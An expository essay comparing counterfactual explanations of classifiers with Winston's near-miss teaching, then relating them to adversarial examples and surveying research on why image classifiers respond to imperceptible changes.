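# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers as the mirror image of near-miss teaching

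## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how does it mirror teaching by near misses?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by a program that sorts cases into classes. It describes a slightly different case that the program would have decided the other way. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. She is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns something about how the decision depends on her income, but nothing about the inside of the software.

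A program of this kind is a classifier. Its input is a list of features, which are measured properties such as income, age or the brightness of a pixel, and its output is a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers get their rule from training data, which consists of many labelled inputs. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Each input can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. With two features the space is a plane, and for a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels it has 10,000 dimensions. The trained classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where its decision switches from one class to another.

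"Slightly different" then means that two points are a short distance apart. Distance can be measured in more than one way, and the choice matters a good deal. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. If one feature changes by 3 and another by 4, the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is 5.

Counterfactual explanations reverse the direction of an older, related method, near-miss teaching, in which a person who knows a concept teaches it to a machine.

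### Learning "arch" from blocks

Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from a handful of toy-block structures. The program works on a description of each structure, a network whose nodes are blocks and whose links are relations between them, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching. The description leaves out the blocks' heights, materials and surface blemishes.

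In a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston went through the lesson. The teacher first shows an arch, two upright bricks with a third across the top. The program takes the description of this arch as its first model of the concept, but the model doesn't yet mark which parts matter. Next the teacher shows three bricks with the same description except that the support links are missing, and labels this "not an arch". Since that is the only difference, the program changes "supports" in its model to "must support". Then the teacher pushes the two pillars together under the top brick, which also makes it not an arch. The only new thing in the description is that the pillars touch, so the program adds "must not touch".

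Both of these non-arches are near misses. A near miss is a non-example that differs from an example of the concept in only one or very few respects that matter. The method depends on keeping the differences few. As Porter (1983) explained in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, if a non-example differs from the current concept in several features, any of them might account for the miss. If the teacher had pushed the pillars together and also painted the top brick green, the program could not have determined whether the rule was about touching or paint.

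Positive examples carry no such danger. The teacher goes on to show an arch with a red top, one with a blue top and one with a wedge for a roof, and the learner makes the model slightly more general after each one. Porter points out that a positive example can differ from the model in any number of ways at once, because its label shows that all the differences are allowed. When the example is negative, any of the differences could be the reason for the label.

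Whether two examples differ in a single way depends on how they are described, though. When the pillars move together, two new links appear in the network, and Winston counts them as one difference with "two manifestations". The move also closes the gap and leaves more of the top brick hanging over the sides, but these changes don't count because the network has no place to record them. In photographs of the same blocks, thousands of pixels would differ.

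Someone has to decide in advance which properties the descriptions contain. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a reconstruction of the arch learner for which the user writes out trees of related terms before the lesson starts. One tree classifies two blocks as either separate or touching, and touching blocks as either "marrying" or "abutting". A feature vocabulary is a set of properties like this, which a person or a model uses to describe inputs and count the differences between them. The same change counts as one small difference for both the teacher and the program because a person wrote the vocabulary they share.

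### The smallest change that flips a decision

Nearly half a century later, lawyers were arguing over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and nobody knew how to explain a network with millions of weights to a layperson. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), three researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation need not describe the weights. Someone refused a loan wants to understand the decision, perhaps to contest it, and to know what would bring a better result next time. For these purposes, it may be enough to know which facts about her the decision depended on.

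They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the classifier gave output p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the output would have been p′. The loan example's figures of £30,000 and £45,000 are also theirs. Many statements fit this form for any one decision, and the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

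Wachter and colleagues call the altered case the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis proposed that a statement of the form "if A were so, C would be so" is true, roughly, when C holds in the worlds most like ours in which A is so. His opening example is that kangaroos without tails would topple over. To judge it, we imagine a world as much like ours as the missing tails allow, and ignore worlds in which kangaroos use crutches. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between worlds, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. They don't try to settle the question, and choose a working measure of distance instead.

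With a distance in hand, finding a counterfactual becomes a search that a computer can carry out:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate altered input, f_w is the classifier with trained weights w, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is the prediction loss, which is large when the classifier's output for x′ is far from y′. The second term is the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance. In practice the algorithm solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. A counterfactual is called valid if it flips the decision.

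The search for a counterfactual uses much the same methods as training, but it adjusts the data while keeping the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to find its counterfactuals equally well.

For the distance they suggest, as a sensible first choice, a weighted L1:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

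MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For each feature k, it is the median distance of people's values in the dataset from the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds, years and exam marks on a common scale, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely. The L1 form also tends to leave most features unchanged. The formula therefore favours both proximity, meaning a small total change, and sparsity, meaning changes to few features.

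They showed how much the counterfactual depends on d by trying several distances on one small network. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They asked what would have to be different for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under the plain squared L2 distance, with race confined to its two permitted codes, the closest counterfactual gave this student a GPA of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6, although American GPAs ordinarily stop at about 4. Raw GPAs span a much smaller range than the exam scores, so even an absurd jump in GPA added little to the distance. Under the weighted L1 distance, the closest counterfactual for the same student and network kept the GPA at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

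### The lesson in reverse

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, drew learning and explaining as a duality. In one half of their diagram, a person gives a machine near misses so that it can learn a concept. In the other half, the machine gives a near miss back so that the person can understand what it learned. Their running example is a family tree in which Ian is Kate's grandfather. Jodie is also a parent of Kate's parent, but she is not a grandfather because she is female. Comparing her with Ian shows that "grandfather" requires a male. Rabold and colleagues proposed that near misses would serve explanation as well as they serve learning, and tested the proposal with an algorithm (GeNME) and a survey of people's preferences.

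In the arch lesson, a person knows the concept and picks the structures to compare, and the program draws the inference. In the loan case, the classifier contains the rule, an optimiser picks the second item of the pair, and the applicant draws the inference. Like the arch program, she reasons that since the two items are almost alike but have different labels, whatever differs between them must account for the change of label. The applicant could herself be called a near miss, because she is a non-example of "someone this bank lends to" and differs from an example in a single respect.

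Rabold and colleagues draw one distinction between the two terms. Their near misses must be individuals already in the data, such as Jodie, whereas a counterfactual can be an input that nobody has ever seen. For example, the applicant with £45,000 and everything else unchanged may not exist.

### A threshold on a line

A problem with only one feature shows how much a well-chosen pair of examples can convey. It comes from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods a teacher who knows a rule can use to choose data for teaching it. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Those below some threshold are negative, and the rest are positive. The learner knows this and must find the threshold to within 0.001.

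A learner given random labelled examples needs about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within about 1/1,000. The threshold lies somewhere between the highest negative and the lowest positive, and n random points on the line are about 1/n apart on average. A learner that can choose its own questions needs only about ten. It asks about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Each answer halves the uncertainty, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024.

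A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples. She shows 0.2995 with the label "negative" and 0.3005 with the label "positive". Any threshold that fits both must lie between them. If the learner wanted the answer to within a millionth, she would still need only two examples, placed closer together.

The arch learner that Bundy documented works similarly, but with relations instead of numbers. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the concept. An example in the grey area between them raises the lower bound, and a near miss there lowers the upper bound. When the bounds meet, the program reports that it has learned the concept.

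The threshold problem can be reversed, so that a person learns the threshold from a trained classifier. Suppose the classifier approves every applicant whose income, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is at least 0.3. Somebody shows her that it refused an applicant at 0.2995 and approved one at 0.3005. If she knows that the rule is a single cut-off on income, she can now place it to within 0.001. She can do this without seeing the classifier's weights, and she needs no more data than the machine did.

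A teacher can choose both items, but an explanation has to start from the applicant's own case, which is seldom so close to the cut-off. If her income is 0.12, the labels "refused" at 0.12 and "approved" at 0.3 would, on their own, leave the cut-off anywhere in between. Knowing that 0.3 is the *nearest* approved income locates the cut-off there, because a lower cut-off would have meant a nearer approved income. In the loan example, likewise, the applicant can place the bank's line at about £45,000, for someone otherwise like her, only because she has reason to think that no smaller rise would have been enough.

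Most learning algorithms could not use that information because, as Zhu and colleagues observe, they typically treat their data as a random sample and do not account for the possibility that someone chose it. A person who knows she is reading an explanation can do better, but she then relies on the search having found the smallest change. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from several random points and keeping the best result, though it may still not be the smallest change.

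The inference is in more serious trouble once a second feature comes in. Let the classifier also see the applicant's savings, scaled from 0 to 1 like her income, and let the two items differ in both:

| | Income | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.2995 | 0.5995 | refused |
| Second applicant | 0.3005 | 0.6005 | approved |

The two items are nearly as close together as before, but the pair no longer reveals the rule. The classifier might look only at income and require at least 0.3, or only at savings and require at least 0.6. It might require both, accept either, or require that income and savings add up to at least 0.9. All five rules fit. Someone who concludes that income made the difference and works to double hers will gain nothing if the rule was about savings. The green paint on the arch caused the same problem, and making the two items more alike does not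 help as long as both features still differ.

Some learners could still learn from such a pair. Zhu and colleagues describe teaching a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Given only one point from each class, it puts the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A teacher can therefore convey any flat boundary, in any number of dimensions, with two points that may differ in every feature. From the pair in the table, this learner would infer that income and savings must add up to 0.9. It reaches a single answer because it has a fixed way of choosing among the rules that fit, and the teacher can rely on that.

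In principle, a person could do the same with a counterfactual. The shortest line from a point to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, so a reader who knew that the boundary was flat and that the optimiser had minimised L2 distance could work out the whole boundary from one explanation. A loan applicant would probably struggle to do this, so the practical remedy for her is a pair that differs in one feature.

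Even then, she can't tell whether savings matter. If savings are 0.6 in both items and only income changes, from 0.2995 to 0.3005, the change in income must account for the change of label. But a rule that uses only income fits this pair, and so does a rule that adds income to savings.

A feature that appears in a counterfactual affects the decision, but a feature that doesn't appear may affect it too. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two codes in the law-school network, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A white student who read only his own explanation could easily and wrongly conclude that race had no effect on the network's decisions. For the same reason, the arch lesson needed a series of near misses.

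### Where the mirror is inexact

Near-miss teaching depends on the student presuming that the teacher is not lying. Winston lists this among his felicity conditions, the covenants that must hold between a teacher and a student for any learning to take place. The arch learner in Bundy's documentation has very little protection if this presumption fails. When evidence looks contradictory, it reports this, tries to revise an earlier choice, and will then "collapse in a heap".

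The arch program learns about arches from a near miss, whereas a loan applicant learns only about one bank's software from a counterfactual explanation. When the teacher labels the touching pillars "not an arch", the label is true of arches. A classifier's "refuse" can hardly be wrong as a report of what the classifier does, but it may be quite wrong about whether the applicant would repay. Wachter and colleagues allow for this by modelling a counterfactual explanation on a statement about somebody's beliefs: if q were false, S would not believe p. Such beliefs, they add, "need not reflect reality". If S trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, it is true that S would not have trusted him had he been born in July, but we learn only about S from this, not about who deserves trust. Similarly, the counterfactuals that changed Black students' race describe a network trained on data known to make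 classifiers biased against them. They are not evidence of how well the students would do.

The reversal also lacks a teacher who has the learner in mind. Winston's conditions for the teacher include knowing what the student already understands and how much the student can hold at once, since a third-grader, unlike a computer, cannot take in a large batch of examples together.

Zhu and colleagues use a short calculation to show that the best teaching example depends on the learner, and that for some learners it is a false one. A teacher wants to convey the slope θ of a line through the origin, y = θx, with a single point. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, any point on the line other than the origin will do. If it uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero with a strength λ, the same point teaches a slope that is too small, and the teacher has to shift y by λθ/x to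 compensate. For example, suppose the true slope is 2, with x = 1 and λ = 1. The point on the line has y = 2, and from it the ridge learner estimates a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher has to show it y = 4, which is not on the line.

The formula for finding counterfactuals contains a classifier, a target and a distance, but no term for the reader. Any knowledge about readers has to go into the distance, which the designer normally chooses once for everybody. Wachter and colleagues chose L1 for its sparsity, because a short list of changes is easier to take in. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since a single one may name only facts that the person cannot alter. Both are reasonable guesses about what readers in general need, made without information about the particular reader.

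Such guesses may work well enough for a table with three or eight named columns, because the columns are already properties that people talk about. In an image, the optimiser can change thousands of pixels, and a tiny change to many of them can be the shortest way across the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues noticed that researchers were already computing such changes to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong.

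## Why does the smallest change that flips a classifier often look like nothing to a person?

An image classifier adds up evidence from thousands of pixels, so changes too faint to see in any one pixel can together flip its decision. Such a change is small by the usual distance measures. People compare photographs by what they show, so they see no difference. A search for the nearest input with a different label will therefore often return an image that looks identical to the original.

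### One search with two names

Researchers were running this search for several years before anyone proposed it as a way to explain decisions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, and found them by looking for a very small change, in L2 distance, that gave an image a wrong label. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the problem that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations share as

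$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_w(x')=y'\neq y$$

Here y is the label that the classifier gives the original input x, and the other symbols are as before. The weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend changes only d. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

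The formula has no term for whether y′ is the right label for x′ or whether a person could see the change. Browne and Swift find it puzzling that one literature treats this computation as a way to explain a network's decisions to anybody, while another treats it as proof that those decisions are brittle.

### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a linear classifier labels grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and adds a constant to get a score. A score of 0 or more means "cat" and anything lower means "dog". If a photograph of a dog scores −1.0, its score must rise by 1.0 for the classifier to label it "cat".

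One way to raise the score by 1.0 is to brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and 10,000 of them add 1.0. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of grey, so each pixel changes by about two and a half levels, which hardly anyone would notice. Another way is to change 100 pixels from black to white or from white to black, depending on the sign of their weights. This also adds 1.0, but 100 pixels are enough to form a line across the picture, which anyone would notice.

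| Change | Shift in score | L2 distance | L1 distance | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pixels by 0.01 | 1.0 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 pixels by 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

L2 distance squares each pixel's change before adding, so a big change to one pixel adds far more to the distance than the same amount spread thinly over many pixels. For this classifier, no change at an L2 distance below 1 can shift the score by 1.0. A search that minimises L2 distance would therefore return the invisible change rather than the visible line, which is ten times farther away.

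The two changes are the same size under L1, so minimising L1 does not favour the one that people can see. In a real classifier the weights differ in size, and minimising L1 pushes the pixels with the largest weights as far as they will go. The resulting change is sparse, but it may be a scatter of specks, because those pixels need not lie next to each other or form a shape.

The direction of each small step matters. If every pixel moves by 0.01 up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total shift is typically only about 0.01, a hundredth of what the flip requires. The dog photograph can therefore keep its label under ordinary camera noise but lose it under a change of the same size whose directions were chosen deliberately.

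The arithmetic comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If no pixel moves by more than ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, a linear classifier's score can shift by up to εmn, which here is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. Deep networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel of a photograph would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave the photograph, although each pixel moved only by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

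### Attacks and explanations give nearly the same answers

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two families of algorithms directly. They started with a linear score f(x) = wᵀx + b, where w is the list of weights and b the constant, and worked out the change δ that each algorithm makes to the input. Let s be the score the person wants and m = s − f(x) the gap still to close. With squared L2 as the distance, the three answers are:

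$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w \qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}}=c\,w$$

In Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's C&W attack, c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label compared with staying close to the original input. Wachter and colleagues' procedure raises the weight on the prediction loss. Lowering λ has the same effect here, because λ multiplies the distance.

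All three algorithms push the input in the same direction, along w, and differ only in how far they push it. When the target score is 0, the decision boundary, the Wachter method's result approaches DeepFool's as λ shrinks towards zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack also matches them when c = m/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues give λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) as the value for exact agreement, but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ, and the expression would divide by zero for the 10,000-pixel classifier, where ‖w‖ = 1. Correcting this doesn't change their conclusion. In the pixel example, the Wachter method moves each pixel by 0.01/(1 + λ), which is 0.0091 when λ is 0.1 and approaches DeepFool's 0.01 as λ falls.

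For settings in which the answers differ, they prove upper limits on how far apart the altered inputs can be. For the Carlini–Wagner attack the limit is

$$\|x_{\text{Wachter}}-x_{\text{C\&W}}\|_p \;\le\; \left\|\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\right)-c\,I\right\|_p \|w\|_p$$

where I is the identity matrix and p selects the distance (1 for L1, 2 for L2). The limit for DeepFool has the same form, with −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the limit tightens when the original score is already near the target, and loosens when the score changes steeply with the input. It can be very loose indeed. In the pixel example, with λ = 0.1 and c = 1, it allows an L2 distance of 9, while the true gap is about 0.09.

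The measured similarity is therefore better evidence than the limits. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the algorithms on three tables of data about people, covering income, bail and credit, with logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network as classifiers. They measured how similarly an explanation algorithm and an attack ranked the changes to the features, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. For the neural network, the Wachter method's correlation with the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97 on the income and bail data. Two methods that use a generative model to keep the result realistic, one an explanation algorithm and the other an attack, agreed even more closely.

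These tables have named columns, so the output of an attack reads like any other counterfactual explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue such explanations are tricking their own models. But all their experiments used L2 distance, so we can't tell from them whether the weighted L1 distance would have made the results of the two kinds of algorithm diverge.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

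Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. Researchers produce them using unsuitable distance measures, which favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible world. They wrote that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. They thought researchers would need a better description of what natural images are like before they could rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

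Browne and Swift reject both reasons. On distance, they cite Jiawei Su and colleagues, who could usually make a network mislabel an image by changing a single pixel. That is the sparsest possible change, and people can see it, but it still explains nothing to them. On possibility, they cite experiments in which adversarial images still fooled networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. People also routinely see edited and artificial images, which nobody considers impossible.

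The single-pixel change is the stronger objection because it shows that sparsity isn't enough. The printed images show only that an adversarial image can exist once somebody makes it, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. Wachter and colleagues could still make the weaker claim that these images are improbable, which may be reason enough to keep them out of an explanation.

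Browne and Swift argue that the difference is whether the features mean anything to the person who receives the explanation. Income, grade averages and body-mass index do. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race or age explains the decision, even though it also gives us a reason to reject it. But learning how red one pixel would have had to be doesn't help anyone understand why a network labelled a photograph "building", even though a list of pixel values is mathematically the same kind of object as a list of incomes and ages. The things a person would mention about a building are spread over many pixels, in different places in every photograph, and Browne and Swift argue that neither sparse nor spread-out changes to pixels will pick them out. They would rather state counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal features, provided that researchers can find out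 what those features mean. Methods based on named concepts use a similar idea.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a case where changing a meaningful feature still tricks the classifier. A bank's online form asks about salary, open loans and number of pets. An applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. The change is sparse because it alters only one column, possible because plenty of people own that many pets, and meaningful because everyone knows what a pet is. It is still a trick, because nothing relevant to her loan has changed. This example is a thought experiment, but Freiesleben also cites Vincent Ballet and colleagues, who attack classifiers of tabular data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision.

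Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by requiring that an adversarial example be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be. A digit classifier that is never wrong would still have counterfactuals. Starting from a 3, the search would return something like a 9 that resembles that 3, and the label "9" would be correct. The classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify an image.

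He adds a lesser difference, in how close the changed input must be to the original. An attacker can use any misclassified input within some tolerance ε of the original, and may prefer one farther past the decision boundary because such examples tend to work on other models too. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different label, because an unnecessary change, like the green paint on the arch, could be mistaken for the reason. If a woman whose application was refused sees an approved applicant with a higher salary and a different gender, she may conclude that gender mattered, even if the classifier ignores it.

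Defining adversarial examples by the true label requires someone to know that label. Many altered images don't show anything, so they have no true label, and Freiesleben's definition leaves them out. Loans raise a different problem, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution acts on a prediction, its decision determines the outcome, so no independent fact remains to check the prediction against.

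The search doesn't use the true label, so whether it returns a mistake depends on the classifier and the data. Freiesleben expects mistakes to be common with images. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that the classifier labels differently therefore probably resembles nothing in the training data and lies in a region where the classifier's labels are unreliable.

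The pets example also shows that the same altered input can be both an attack and an explanation. It exposes a vulnerability in the bank's system, but "you would have got the loan with two more pets" is also an excellent explanation for an honest applicant who was refused, because it shows that the rule depends on something absurd and gives her grounds to contest it. She can use this explanation because she knows what pets are and can judge whether they should count. If the change were a faint pattern across 10,000 pixels, she wouldn't know what it meant or whether it should count. She couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or detected something real, and researchers disagree about that too.

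### Why classifiers respond to faint patterns

Szegedy and colleagues offered an analogy with fractions, which make up a vanishing share of the numbers on a line, yet lie as close as you like to any point. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns this into a toy classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. The classifier labels every number correctly except fractions, which it always gets wrong. A number picked at random is almost certainly not a fraction, so a test would find no errors, although every number has errors right beside it. If image classifiers are like this, their errors lie in tiny pockets that real images hardly ever fall into. A counterfactual from such a pocket would reveal a quirk of the model and nothing about cats or dogs. Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why a network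 would learn such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues think a plain linear rule with enough inputs is sufficient to explain this. They tested their one-step attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by changing each pixel by 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily. Different networks also often mislabel the same adversarial example, which makes more sense if they share a linear tendency than if each has its own scattered pockets of errors. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that such classifiers haven't learned the concepts behind the labels, and compare them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on natural inputs.

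Tanay and Griffin dispute the arithmetic behind this. Adding pixels increases the combined effect of many small changes, but it also increases the score, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by more than 50. To fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits, they had to change the small images by an L2 distance of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. The distance grew roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and the changes were just as visible on the large images as on the small ones.

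The objection also applies to the 10,000-pixel example. A uniformly mid-grey image would score 0, and an image that matched the weights perfectly, with every pixel fully black or white, would score 50. The dog scores only −1.0, so the weights barely match the photograph. A small change is enough to flip the label because of that poor match as well as the number of pixels.

Tanay and Griffin showed that a flat boundary and many pixels aren't enough to produce adversarial examples. They used 10,000-pixel images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh all the pixels on the right about equally. The shortest way from a black image to the decision boundary is to turn the whole right half grey, at an L2 distance of about 35, and a person would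 also place the grey image between the classes. Continuing in the same direction turns the right half white, which makes the image a real member of the other class.

They explain adversarial examples by the angle of the boundary. Real data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier's accuracy on real data says little about how it treats the directions in which they hardly vary. The loan example can illustrate this. Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, as u from her payslips and v from her tax return, both scaled from 0 to 1, and that the two figures always agree. Here are two rules it might use:

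$$u \ge 0.3 \qquad\qquad u + 100\,(u-v) \ge 0.3$$

The two rules treat every real applicant alike, because u − v is always zero for them. For someone with an income of 0.12, the smallest change that satisfies the rule on the left is a rise of 0.18 in u. The rule on the right needs only a rise of about 0.0009 in u and an equally small fall in v. Its boundary is almost parallel to the line on which all real applicants lie, and they are all very close to it. Nobody could tell the two rules apart by testing them on real applicants, even though their smallest flipping changes differ by a factor of more than 100.

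Real data are rarely perfectly flat, but near-flatness is enough. Tanay and Griffin calculate a case in which the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. The boundary's tilt towards the flat direction can increase from 9° to 81° while only 0.2% of the data get a different label.

Tilting the boundary towards a flat direction can make the classifier more accurate if that direction carries real information about the class. Tanay and Griffin regard the resulting adversarial examples as a drawback that comes with better performance, and a classifier tilted this way may differ from us without being wrong. Any further tilt is a mistake called overfitting, in which the classifier adapts to accidents of its training data. Stronger regularisation (a penalty on extreme weights during training) reduces it.

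Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the faint patterns are always as meaningless as they look. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown the pattern that fools a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, and remarked that people wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between those digits. Tanay and Griffin compared the classifier's weights with the average 3 minus the average 7, and the two images look much alike. But they accept that the patterns that fool deep networks on photographs are dominated by fine detail that nobody can interpret.

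Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, go furthest in defending the model. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well but that people can't make sense of and a tiny change can reverse. In their main test, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts, they altered images until a network gave them a new target label, then trained a second network on the altered images as if the target labels were correct. A picture that plainly shows a dog could therefore be labelled "cat". When the target labels were random, the second network could have learned only from the non-robust features, yet it learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled images.

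This is strong evidence that at least some of the patterns are real, because a network that learned only from quirks of another network's weights should have been useless on ordinary photographs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier uses evidence about cats that people don't. A counterfactual made of such patterns then accurately shows what the classifier's decision depends on, but in terms of features that no person has concepts for.

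Their account may not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* sets apart "adversarial bugs", which don't use predictive features and seem to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides predictive patterns into two kinds. Some are artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to what people see. These are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of what people mean by the class. Other patterns look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with ones that people recognise, so a change that looks like noise may be related to the shape of an ear, for example.

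A person can't tell by looking whether an invisible change reflects a bug in one network, a quirk of how people collected the photographs, or a trace of something catlike. On all these accounts, the altered photograph still shows a dog and "cat" is the wrong label. The accounts differ on what the classifier learned that led to that label, which is what an explanation should show.

### How much of image space counts as "cat"

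Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how differently networks and people divide the space of images. For a given network and class, they studied the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step until the network's confidence passed 90%, then estimated how many dimensions the samples span. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is 1 if the samples vary only along a single line, and equals the total number of dimensions if they vary equally in every direction.

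Salvatore and colleagues studied small colour images made up of 3,072 numbers each. The images that a standard network counts as one class spanned about 3,060 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class spanned about 10. For larger images of 150,528 numbers each, the figures were more than 130,000 and roughly 20. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The images it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" spanned more than 135,000 dimensions, as did those it matched with a string of random letters.

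A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog has an image near it that the classifier labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distances for a simplified case where the class is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If the ellipsoid spans only a few dimensions, the average squared L2 distance from a random image to it is about 500, only slightly less than to another random image. If it spans all of them, the average drops to about 50.

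They checked the idea on 18 networks, many of them trained to resist attacks. The better a network resisted, the fewer dimensions its classes spanned and the farther random images were from them. This correlation doesn't prove that the number of dimensions makes networks fragile, but the ellipsoid shows how it could. Even the most resistant networks had classes of about 250 dimensions. In a few of their most compact classes, the samples began to look like recognisable dogs, horses and deer.

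The gap between networks and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The human side of the comparison includes only photographs, but people also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and badly faded prints, so a human concept must span more dimensions than photographs do. It would still span far fewer than 3,060 dimensions, since people don't see cats in static.

### Changes that people see and models ignore

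Nearly all the images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled look like static. A network can therefore give the same confident label to a photograph of a cat and a screen full of noise, even though a person sees almost nothing in common between them.

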